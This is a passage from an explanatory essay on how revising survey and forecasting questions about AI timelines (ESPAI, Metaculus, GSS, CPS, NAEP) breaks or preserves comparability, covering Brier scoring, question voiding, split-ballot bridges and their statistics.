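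The HLMI results are harder still to interpret. New respondents in 2019 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 answers, which the team recalculated with its own averaging method. Zhang and colleagues describe this as stability, but most of the changes to the definition make HLMI easier to reach, so the date should have moved earlier if beliefs had stayed the same. Researchers may have come to expect slower progress while the easier definition hid the shift, or they may have paid little attention to the definition. Nobody can tell which, because none of the new respondents saw the old definition.

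The team kept the old definition for a panel of 49 people whose answers it could match to their 2016 answers. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. That fits the idea of a hidden shift, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the average estimated chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 42% to 25%, while the 27 who gave years showed no clear change.

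AI Impacts replied that much of the 2019 data is "not directly comparable" with its own surveys, especially since differences in framing can have large effects. Even questions that the 2019 team had not rewritten are hard to compare. The 2019 survey used the same question about the long-run effect of HLMI, but most respondents saw it with the new definition of HLMI. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that the effect would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", compared with 5% in 2016 and 2022. Researchers may have worried less in 2019, or they may have been thinking of a less powerful kind of AI.

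Commenting on Grace's (2022) post announcing that year's results, Markus Anderljung of the 2019 team objected that the returning respondents had received exactly the questions they answered in 2016. Stein-Perlman, for AI Impacts, agreed that the panel's answers were comparable. However, the 2019 paper qualifies Anderljung's claim for the milestones. The dates on the form had changed, so the team could not test the raw answers of panelists who gave probabilities.

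### What revision costs

Organizers cannot know whether a flaw in a question is harmless unless they test a better wording. Grace came to think that the phrase "extremely bad" in an ESPAI question left it unclear how bad the outcome had to be. In 2022 she kept the old question and added two that explicitly mention human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answers to the new questions were 5% and 10%, against 5% for the old one. The ambiguity had apparently not inflated the old answers, so rewriting the question would have broken the series for little gain. This result gives some support to opponents of revision, who can say that most flaws are tolerable, but Grace learned it only by asking clearer questions.

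One revision is also rarely enough. If Gallup had added television to its news question in the 1950s, the question would have been out of date again by the 1990s, when the internet spread. Better drafting can slow this down. Smith advises organizers to use standard terms, such as "marijuana", which outlast slang. They can also leave out the details most likely to age, for instance by letting people name their preferred news source themselves. Where repeated updates are unavoidable, as with income brackets, organizers can set the rule for updating in advance instead of deciding again in each wave.

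The most serious drawback of revising a question is that nobody can ask the new version of earlier years' respondents. Changes in how researchers sort the answers are an exception. For example, the GSS adopted finer categories for religion that can be merged back into the old ones. If a survey runs *n* waves with the old wording and *m* with the new one, the revision removes *n* × *m* direct comparisons between pairs of waves. In a series of ten waves, that is 9 of the 45 pairs if the organizers revise after the first wave and 25 if they wait until after the fifth. Organizers should therefore revise a question early if it needs repair. The count overstates the loss when the old question no longer measures what it was meant to, since comparisons with its later waves would have been misleading anyway.

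Readers tend to compare forecasts across surveys even when the questions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom with ESPAI's 2016 and 2023 waves and finds "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates". But the dates went from about midcentury to 2061 and then to 2047, so the first change was toward later estimates. Zhang and colleagues, who knew of 19 such surveys going back to 1972, concluded that forecasts had moved later since 2016, though they noted that definitions varied from survey to survey. Organizers who revise a question can at least discourage such comparisons by giving the new version a new name. The 2019 team called its concept "human-level" instead of "high-level" machine intelligence, but used the abbreviation HLMI for both.

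## The case for closing a flawed question and writing a new one

Forecasting platforms treat a question as an agreement with the people who answer it. Metaculus, a website where thousands of volunteers forecast public events, describes the rules for deciding a question's outcome (its resolution criteria) as "akin to a legal contract". Forecasters accept those rules when they take part. If the text is flawed, the platform may clarify it narrowly, apply it as written, or void the question. Anyone who wants a better question writes a new one under a new name.

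Unlike rewriting a flawed question, closing it and writing a new one preserves the wording that earlier respondents answered. Their forecasts keep their value because readers can still check them against that wording, and forecasts on the new question form a separate record.

### Why scoring needs a fixed event

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gave, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

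Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single good score may be luck, so organizers average over many questions.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast whether an AI system will translate *a* novel as well as a professional by the end of the year. Ana says 80% and Ben says 30%. In the autumn, an AI system translates a simple thriller to that standard but fails on more literary novels. An editor then decides that the question should have been about *any* novel and changes the text.

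| Text used for scoring | Outcome | Ana (80%) | Ben (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A novel" | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| "Any novel" | No | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |

Ana was far more accurate on the question she answered, but the edit gives Ben the better score. Ana might have said 10% if the editor had originally asked her about any novel.

The mere possibility of an edit also distorts forecasts. The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If Ana believes the probability is *b* and reports *p*, her expected score is

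*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*²

This is lowest when *p* = *b*. But suppose she puts the probability at 80% if the question says "a novel" and 30% if it says "any novel", and sees a 20% chance that the editor will switch from the first wording to the second. Her best answer is now 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%, or 70%, which is not her forecast for either version.

The chance that a question will be voided also affects how forecasters should answer it. If a forecaster gives "yes" a 30% chance, "no" 30% and voiding 40%, she should answer 50%, because only "yes" and "no" outcomes count towards her score. If a question can only end in "yes" or be voided, forecasters should answer close to 100%, however unlikely the event is. Metaculus may void questions that have no clear way to resolve as "no".

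### Rules for clarifying and voiding questions

When Metaculus administrators decide whether to clarify an open question, they mainly consider whether doing so is fair to people who have already answered. Metaculus considers a clarification most appropriate if the question has not been open for long, if its criteria contradict each other, or if the clarification adds missing detail without substantially changing the question's meaning.

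Since April 2023, Metaculus has had two ways of voiding a question. It resolves a question as *Ambiguous* when the facts are unclear, such as when news reports conflict. It declares a question *Annulled* when the facts are clear but the question is not, perhaps because one of its assumptions has failed. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Before annulment existed, Metaculus asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already done so when the question opened, which the question's writer had not known, and Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous.

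The rules allow for common sense. For example, a question about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city by 2030 is obviously about a new detonation, not those of 1945. If a data source disappears, the administrators try to find an equivalent unless the question's wording rules that out. If an event happens while forecasting is still open, they can move the closing time to an earlier point, when the outcome was still uncertain. Similarly, if news breaks in the middle of a survey wave, survey organizers could leave out answers that arrived after the news.

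Someone still has to interpret the contract. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal products for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant", and the parties needed an arbiter. Under its *Rules for Competitions*, Metaculus decides every outcome "at its sole discretion".

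Polymarket, where people trade on the outcomes of events, intervenes more freely. According to the Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*, the platform may interpret a vague term more narrowly than most traders had assumed, usually gives no detailed reasons, and in exceptionally rare cases promises in advance to make no clarifications. Prediction platforms therefore differ in how much they let an organizer adjust a contract after people have relied on it.

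Voiding a question can also reward people for keeping quiet about its flaws. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a discussion on the play-money prediction site Manifold, a commenter describes bettors who notice an ambiguity, bet on the side with the higher payoff, and object to the wording only if the ruling goes against them. Metaculus discourages this by demanding stronger evidence for complaints that nobody raised while the question was open.

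The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected AI forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, and the research group Epoch AI analyzed the results. One question concerned OpenAI's own rating of the risk that its models could be used to persuade people. The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that the rating would rise from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category from its risk framework, and the organizers left the question without a result. They could have substituted another measure of persuasion, but the respondents had not forecast it.

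Several weeks after releasing the survey, the organizers updated the reference numbers in its background information, including the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. A new OpenAI model had raised that score from 55% to 71.7%. Epoch AI found that some people who predicted slower progress had reasoned from the old figure. Forecasters can therefore see different evidence in the same survey even when a question's criteria stay fixed.

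Reported outcomes can also change. The median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%. Epoch AI first reported a final score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. Such a correction is legitimate because it brings the result closer to the event people forecast, but it means a published accuracy record can change long after the forecasters have finished.

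### Metaculus's questions on general AI

One of Metaculus's best-known AI questions asks when "weakly general" AI will be publicly known. To count, a single system must complete four tasks, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* sets out:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges that it is the human;
- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that requires knowledge of the world;
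- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted all of these tasks except the game as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. Because these are three different models, his list does not show that any single system had met even three of the criteria. A newer model could probably pass all three tests, but it would still have to learn the game.

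Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* quotes an earlier median forecast of October 18, 2025 for weakly general AI. When that date passed, the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement was still unmet by Mollick's count. On a separate question about learning the game in under 30 minutes, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, the median moved from July 27, 2025 in an earlier version to April 29, 2026 in a later reading. That is a delay of nine months during a period when AI was advancing quickly elsewhere. Probably few developers were trying to master the game, just as few may have tried to beat the best players at Angry Birds.

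An organizer who wanted to measure general ability might now drop the game requirement. But on Manifold, one trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the game and the single-system requirement. People who forecast late dates on Metaculus may have reasoned the same way. If so, removing either condition would penalize them for reading the question carefully.

Metaculus has a separate, harder question about the first general AI system. It includes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine, according to the copy in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. About 1,800 people had made forecasts by early 2026. Between February 26 and March 15, the median moved seven months earlier, from April 2033 to September 2032, according to two copies saved by the Longterm Wiki. The wording did not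 cause this change, but forecasters in general may not have changed their minds, because the platform gives recent forecasts more weight and participants choose when to update.

Even the harder question may be too easy. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its creator would decide the system that meets the Metaculus criteria is not really general. One forecaster who thought an existing definition was out of date opened a new Metaculus question with a more thorough one, as platforms recommend.

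More detailed resolution criteria do not always improve a question. A comment on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* points out that the more precise the criteria are, the more likely they are to drift away from the headline question that readers care about. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) likewise argues that well-defined tournament questions do not represent the messiness of real situations. The weakly general AI question has this problem. Its criteria are specific enough to score, but the date it produces may depend mostly on when someone tests a capable model on an old video game.

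### The Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute tested frozen questions on a larger scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity and shorter-term developments, and encouraged them to persuade one another. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a month before ChatGPT came out.

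By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these were about AI milestones: scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and a gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

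| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Nobody had changed the questions, so a later redefinition can't explain the errors. But these four results are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones, because faster progress in language models would have raised all of them. On short-run questions across all subjects, experts answering within their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat simple rules such as assuming the current trend would continue.

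Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress more than other forecasters did in two other comparisons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarizes an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margin, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the following 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had.

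One of the tournament's questions that will resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Naming a judge avoids a list of tasks that may become outdated, but it makes the outcome depend on one person's standard, which may also change before 2030.

### Accuracy without a trend in belief

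One objection to replacing questions is that a series of closed questions shows how accurate forecasts were, but not how expert opinion changed over time. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened in July 2022 and closed in June 2025. Its page also lists newer questions, with median forecasts of 51.9% for the best score on Humanity's Last Exam before 2026 and 96.7% for the hard part of QuALITY by 2030. Those numbers can't be used to tell whether forecasters have become more optimistic, because the tests differ in difficulty and the deadlines are four years apart. If a survey replaces a question after every wave, no two waves share the same wording.

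Defenders of closing questions can reply that a question may stay open for years. Forecasters on Metaculus can revise their answers at any time, so the general AI question already provides a series of forecasts with constant wording. The series lasts until the question closes, although the mix of active forecasters can change.

Supporters of replacing flawed questions can also reply that accuracy can be tracked over time even when the questions change. Brier scores put yes-or-no questions about different events on a common scale, although some questions are harder than others. In Steinhardt's experiment, machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters were still underestimating progress. Two surveys that record only beliefs could show both groups becoming more optimistic, but not which group had been too cautious.

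A chain of short-term questions can identify people who predict next year's benchmarks well, but so far it offers little help in choosing between their views of 2100. Nobody can yet score a forecast that HLMI will arrive in 2047, and good short-term forecasters may have no special insight into the long term. In the Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk.

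The contract argument is also weaker for surveys than for tournaments. ESPAI respondents do not compete for a score, and changing a question in the next wave does not alter the event that earlier respondents forecast. The organizers can still score the old answers against the old text, as long as they keep that text and do not present both versions as one series. They can also keep asking the old question after introducing its replacement. Metaculus can keep two versions open for years because forecasters choose which to answer, but a survey that runs both has to use more of its respondents' time or divide them between the versions.

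## The case for asking the old and new versions together

Organizers who want both a better question and an unbroken series can ask the two versions in the same wave. Smith recommends this as the way to follow both of his laws, and warns researchers to "never simply delete the old and add the new measures". A *bridge* is the difference between the average answers to the two versions in that wave. Because everyone answers at the same time, the difference can't be due to the passage of time or a change in belief.

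A bridge could have separated changes in belief from the effect of the new wording in the example of the 100 experts, whose average forecast fell from 40% to 30% when "a novel" became "any novel". Suppose the organizers had kept "a novel" for a random half of the experts in the second year, and that half had answered 37% on average. Forecasts on the old wording would then have fallen only by the three points expected from the passage of time, and the new wording would account for the other seven. But with only 50 people per version, a seven-point gap could easily be chance.

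### Ways to keep the old series

The simplest methods leave the original question unchanged. The GSS did this when it introduced finer codes for religion, which can be merged back into the old ones, and when it added a question on cohabitation. Answers to the original question stay comparable across surveys as long as any added question comes after it.

*Dual coding* means sorting the same answers by both an old scheme and a new one. The GSS asks people to describe their jobs in their own words and then assigns each job a census code. Around 1980, the Census Bureau adopted a fundamentally new set of codes that handled emerging occupations better. The GSS used the old codes through 1990 and the new ones from 1988, so jobs from three years of interviews have both, and researchers can see which new codes the jobs in each old category received.

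Organizers of forecasting surveys can do the same when they change how they process answers. Some ESPAI respondents write "never" when asked for a number of years. In 2022 the organizers replaced such answers with the latest year that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. Anyone with the raw answers can apply both methods to both waves. Grace and colleagues report that the exact size of the upper limit made no difference to their analysis.

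Dual coding doesn't help when the question itself has changed, because nobody knows how a respondent would have answered the other version. Organizers can instead use a *split ballot*, giving different versions to randomly chosen parts of one sample. The GSS has done this since 1984 with its questions on whether the country spends too much, too little or the right amount on 11 problems. Smith (2006) describes the design in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*. In 1984, a third of the sample received the usual wording, a third short labels such as "law enforcement", and a third longer descriptions. From 1985 on, half received the usual wording and half the short labels. The original series, which began in 1973, therefore continues with a smaller sample.

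Across 15 rounds of the General Social Survey (GSS), with about 29,300 respondents, the share who said the country spent too little was 43.7 percentage points lower for "welfare" than for "assistance to the poor". It was 26.3 points higher for "solving the problems of the big cities" than for "assistance to big cities". Other changes, such as shortening "the space exploration program" to "space exploration", hardly mattered. If the GSS had replaced "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" instead of asking both, Americans would have appeared to become far more generous between one survey and the next.

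Organizers can also put both versions to everyone, but a person's first answer may influence the second. Some people will try to be consistent, and others will assume they are expected to give two different answers. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, quotes a warning from the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser that order effects can be very large and are hard to predict. Organizers can guard against these effects by randomizing which version comes first. The first answers alone then form an ordinary split ballot, which organizers can compare with the full results.

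### The arithmetic of a bridge

The bridge itself is a subtraction:

bridge = mean of new version − mean of old version

Its standard error measures how far it is likely to be off because of chance differences between the people who received each version. For a split ballot,

standard error = √(s²/n₁ + s²/n₂)

where *s* is the standard deviation of individual answers (a measure of how widely they spread) and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people who answered each version. In 2023, ESPAI received around 250 estimates for each of its 39 tasks. If the organizers had split these evenly between two wordings, and *s* was 15 years, the standard error would have been √(225/125 + 225/125), or about 1.9 years. A 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.7 years in each direction. Between 2022 and 2023, by comparison, the expected dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved by an average of only one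 year. To halve the standard error, the organizers would need four times as many people.

This uncertainty enters every later comparison across the change. Suppose a survey with 250 new respondents per wave uses the old wording in wave 1, splits wave 2, and uses only the new wording from wave 3. The estimated change between waves 1 and 3 is

(new mean in wave 3 − bridge) − old mean in wave 1

and its standard error is √(225/250 + 3.6 + 225/250), or 2.3 years. It would have been 1.3 years if the wording had stayed the same. Further waves don't reduce the error in the bridge, because every comparison across the change uses the same estimate. If the bridge is two years too large, all of them are off by two years in the same direction. Repeating the split does help. Three such waves would cut the bridge's standard error from 1.9 to 1.1 years, provided the wording effect stayed the same.

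A bridge between the old and new versions of a question is usually more precise if everyone answers both, because differences between people largely cancel out. The standard error is then √(2s²(1 − r)/n), where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers to each version, *r* is the correlation between a person's two answers, and *n* is the number of people. With 250 people, a standard deviation of 15 years and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.6 years. The formula doesn't account for any bias from question order.

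### Medians and skewed answers

A few extremely large answers can distort a mean. If one person in a group of 125 writes "never" and the organizers record that as 100 million years, the group's mean rises by 800,000 years. To compare the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who gave dates, Grace and colleagues used trimmed means, which leave out a set share of the highest and lowest answers. The trimmed mean for HLMI moved 12.5 years closer, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. The trimmed mean for proving publishable mathematical theorems barely moved, but the interval extended about seven years in each direction. Organizers could use the same method to compare two versions of a question within one wave.

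Medians are less sensitive than means to extreme answers, but they can hide a wording effect. Suppose three experts answer 10, 20 and 90 years, and a new wording would add 30 years to the last answer only. The mean rises by ten years while the median stays at 20. A bridge of zero is correct for this group's median, but it may be wrong in a later wave, when the middle respondent could be someone the wording affects. Because people also favor round numbers when they give probabilities, a median can stay at 5% while many answers change, then jump to 10% when a few more change.

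The safest bridge uses the statistic the survey publishes. For ESPAI, this means fitting and averaging the curves separately for each version, then subtracting one 50% date from the other. The organizers can estimate the bridge's uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. They draw thousands of random samples from each version's respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, then repeat the whole calculation each time and measure the spread of the results.

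### The US labor force survey of 1994

The US government calculates its unemployment rate from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. In *The CPS after the Redesign*, Polivka and Miller (1998) explain why the survey needed new questions. For example, it used "layoff" for a temporary loss of work, but by the late 1980s most people used the word for a permanent one. A national commission had recommended changes in the 1970s, but the government could not make several of them because it lacked money for a large sample to measure their effects.

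Before the Current Population Survey switched to a new questionnaire in January 1994, interviewers used it with a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month while the main survey continued with the old one. This parallel survey ran from July 1992 to December 1993. Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb, in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, reported that unemployment in 1993 averaged half a percentage point higher in the parallel survey, with monthly gaps of 0.1 to 0.7 points. The new questionnaire therefore seemed likely to raise the official rate by half a point.

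In January 1994 the two surveys swapped questionnaires, but the parallel survey's unemployment rate remained higher through May. If the new questions had caused the gap, its rate should have become the lower one. Something else about the parallel survey was therefore raising its rate. Supervisors mentioned that its interviewers each had fewer households, so they had more time to follow up with people who did not respond at first.

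The swap made it possible to separate the two effects. Let *M* be the effect of the new method and *P* the effect of being in the parallel survey. The gap between the parallel survey and the main one is then

before the swap: *P* + *M*
after the swap: *P* − *M*

Half the difference between the two gaps gives *M*, and half their sum gives *P*. Polivka and Miller used a fuller model that accounted for the overlap between monthly samples. They estimated *M* at 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.08, and *P* at 0.41 points. A researcher using the first bridge to compare 1993 with later years would have raised the 1993 unemployment rate from 6.8% to 7.3%, but the corrected bridge raises it only to 6.9%. A larger parallel survey would not have fixed the mistake, because the households' answers differed for a systematic reason.

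The correction assumes that each questionnaire worked the same way before and after January 1994. Polivka and Miller could not fully test this assumption, but a separate estimate from employment and unemployment insurance data also came to about 0.08 points. Even the corrected comparison combines the effects of the new wording and the switch to laptops, because there was no money to put the old questionnaire on laptops and the new one was too complex for paper.

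The redesign had little effect on the overall unemployment rate, but it cut the share of workers counted as part-time for economic reasons by about 20% and raised the unemployment rate for men aged 65 and over by 69%. Survey organizers therefore need a separate bridge for each result they want to compare over time.

Organizers also have to decide whether to add the bridge or multiply by it. For men aged 65 and over, Polivka and Miller offer a choice between adding 1.93 points and multiplying by 1.69. An old rate of 2% becomes 3.9% by addition and 3.4% by multiplication, and an old rate of 5% becomes 6.9% by addition and 8.5% by multiplication. They recommend multiplication for long periods, when the rate may have changed a lot. The government left its published figures unchanged and provided the adjustments for researchers.

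### The 1986 reading results

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students, had to link its old and new test versions after the change had already caused problems. Its 1986 results showed a large drop in reading performance since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds, according to *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988). Drops that steep in two years seemed implausible. The 1986 test reused questions from 1984 but changed the booklets, so students saw the questions in a different context.

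NAEP delayed the results and planned a bridge for 1988, in which a sample of students would take both the 1984 and 1986 tests (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). Most members of an expert panel blamed changes in the test's design and administration, but the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall argued that the declines were real (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*).

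The later analysis mostly supported the majority. It concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, then returned to its earlier level by 1988 (Rothman, 1990, *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*). The changed context probably accounted for the large drops. Chall may have been right that reading declined, but the decline was much smaller than the original results suggested.

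NAEP still withheld the 1986 results because its researchers did not fully understand them. The late bridge had identified a likely cause, but the data were still not trustworthy. The researchers recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. When NAEP introduced a modified trend test in 2004, it also ran a bridge in almost the same format as the 1999 test, and kept some science and writing questions to preserve the context. For the same reason, a forecasting survey that tests a new wording should keep the surrounding questions identical for both groups. If it also plans to reorder the questions, it should compare the entire old questionnaire with the entire new one.

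### Repairing ESPAI's 40-year date

ESPAI could use a split ballot to deal with the mistaken 40-year date in the probability version of its HLMI question. The 2023 results for this version include 837 people. In the next wave, the organizers could randomly ask half of the people who get this version about 40 years and the other half about 50, and keep everything else the same. The first half would continue the old series, and the second would have the same dates as FAOL.

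With about 418 people per version and a standard deviation of 15 years, the bridge would have a standard error of about one year. The standard deviation may well be larger, since the fitted curves sometimes extend far past the last date on the form. If it were 30 years, the standard error would be about two years. The published HLMI date also includes answers from people who respond in years and never see these dates, so the effect on that date would be roughly half as large.

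The organizers should decide beforehand how large an effect they can ignore. Suppose they choose three years. These invented results would justify different decisions:

| 50-year version minus 40-year version | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | −1.5 to 2.5 | Switch to 50 and treat the answers as one series, with a note |
| 6 years | 4 to 8 | Switch to 50, mark the break and use the bridge for comparisons with recent waves |
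| 3 years | −2 to 8 | Keep 40 for the main series and repeat the split |
| Large only for people with late forecasts | Varies by group | Keep both versions for now, because no single correction fits everyone |

An interval from −2 to 8 years includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. That result would not justify merging the two versions, because the difference could still be as large as eight years. The organizers can treat the answers as one series only if the whole interval lies within the three-year margin.

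ESPAI has already merged two versions of another question after a test of this kind. In 2023 it asked how much priority AI safety research should have, and half the forms included research on bias in AI models as an extra example. The answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, and the organizers combined all 1,329 of them because the difference was not significant. That reason would not have been enough in a small sample, but with this many answers the 95% interval for the difference runs only from about −0.14 to 0.08 standard deviations, so combining them was reasonable.

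Even a precise conversion between old and new answers for the 40-year date would be unreliable for the 2016 survey, because that survey's combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell after the last date on the form.

The organizers could instead keep asking about 10, 20 and 40 years and add 50 years on the next page. This would leave the original answers intact and allow a direct comparison of HLMI and FAOL at 50 years. But respondents would already have given a probability for 40 years, so their answers would not show how people respond when 50 is the only distant date they see. The split ballot is the better test, and ESPAI has enough respondents for it.

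### Cost and small groups of experts

Many expert surveys have too few respondents to split between the old and new versions. If a Delphi study gives each version to 15 of its 30 experts, and answers have a standard deviation of 15 years, the estimated difference between versions has a standard error of 5.5 years. The study could easily miss a wording effect of ten years. If all 30 experts answer both versions and the correlation between their two answers is 0.8, the standard error falls to 1.7 years. For small groups, this gain is probably worth the extra time and the risk of order effects.

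Offering more money doesn't always recruit more experts. In 2023 ESPAI tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered them $50 each, but only 15% took part. With limited respondents, organizers may have to ask both versions only for their most important questions. The 2019 survey of AI researchers would have been a good place to do this, since it could have given some of its new respondents the old definition of HLMI. When a survey asks only the new version, researchers have to estimate the effect of the revision afterwards from the series itself, which requires assumptions about how opinion would otherwise have moved.

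### How long a bridge lasts

The effect of a new wording can change after the organizers have measured it. The GSS spending questions are unusually good evidence on this question because the survey repeated the experiment for 20 years. Smith found no statistically significant change in the wording effect for eight of the 11 questions. The gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" stayed between 38 and 47 points.

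The other three wording effects changed over time. In 1984, the share who wanted more spending was 12.8 points higher for "halting the rising crime rate" than for "law enforcement", but only 4.6 points higher in 2004. The difference between "dealing with drug addiction" and "drug rehabilitation" fell from 16.5 points in 1984 to about zero in 1990 and 1991, and was 5.4 points in 2004. If the GSS had dropped the original wordings after 1984 and used that year's differences to estimate support under them, its 2004 estimates would have been 8 points too high for crime and 11 points too high for drugs. Chance probably explains part of this, since a single year's estimate has a standard error of around two points, but Smith considered the pattern too consistent to be random.

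Smith suggests that the crime effect may have shrunk because more people realized that crime was no longer rising, though there is no easy way to test this. If so, the false premise that made the question need repair also made the bridge fail. Similarly, in AI forecasting surveys, an outdated description of what AI can "currently" do may have little effect in one wave and a larger one three years later, when more respondents notice that it is wrong.

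Organizers can guard against this by continuing to give the old version to a small part of the sample. If 10% of ESPAI's 837 respondents kept the 40-year date and answers had a standard deviation of 15 years, the estimated difference between the versions would have a standard error of about 1.7 years in each survey. That is precise enough to reveal a large drift in the difference, though not small changes, and 90% of respondents would still get the new version.

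Two questions are not interchangeable even if the gap between their answers is stable. Researchers could subtract 43.7 points from the answers about "assistance to the poor" and get a good estimate of average support for spending on "welfare" in most years. But if a scandal turned people against welfare programs without changing their sympathy for the poor, the converted series would not show the drop in support.

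## How far wording moves experts' answers

A bridge takes up respondents' time, so organizers need some idea beforehand of which edits need one. An edit matters for a trend if it moves answers by about as much as the real changes the survey is meant to detect. Smith found that wording effects among the American public ranged from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points. Wording might affect AI researchers less, because they know their subject far better than most people know the welfare budget. ESPAI's organizers have tested this by giving different versions of some questions to randomly chosen respondents.

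### Years or probabilities

The largest test varies the form of the answer. In the *year version* of ESPAI's timing questions, people give years for set probabilities, and in the *probability version* they give probabilities for set years. Each person is randomly assigned one version for the whole survey, so the two groups are alike on average. Both versions define HLMI identically. Yet in 2023, Grace and colleagues found that a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away based on answers to the year version, and 34 years away based on answers to the probability version.

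In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 data and found the gap in the raw answers. In the year version, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. In the probability version, the median chance was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Forecasts for narrower milestones show the same pattern. When asked for probabilities, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. When asked for years, about 85% of respondents put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier.

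One possible reason is that the year version asks when the probability will reach 90%, which assumes that it will, while a skeptic given the probability version can answer 0% for all three years. This is only a guess, and Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate.

The 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. Suppose the gap was 17 years in both waves and researchers' expectations really did move 13 years closer. Organizers who used only one version per wave could have reported very different changes:

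| Version in 2022 | Version in 2023 | Reported change in HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Either | The same one | 13 years closer |
| Year | Probability | 4 years further away |
| Probability | Year | 30 years closer |

If the organizers gave the year version to three quarters of respondents instead of half, the combined date would also move about four years earlier, even if no one's beliefs changed.

ESPAI's organizers avoided this problem by using both versions in both waves and weighting them equally. Grace and colleagues also point out that even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was sooner than the previous wave's combined forecast of 37 years. Forecasts also became shorter among people who answered in years, so the form of the answer can't explain the shift.

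### Tasks or occupations

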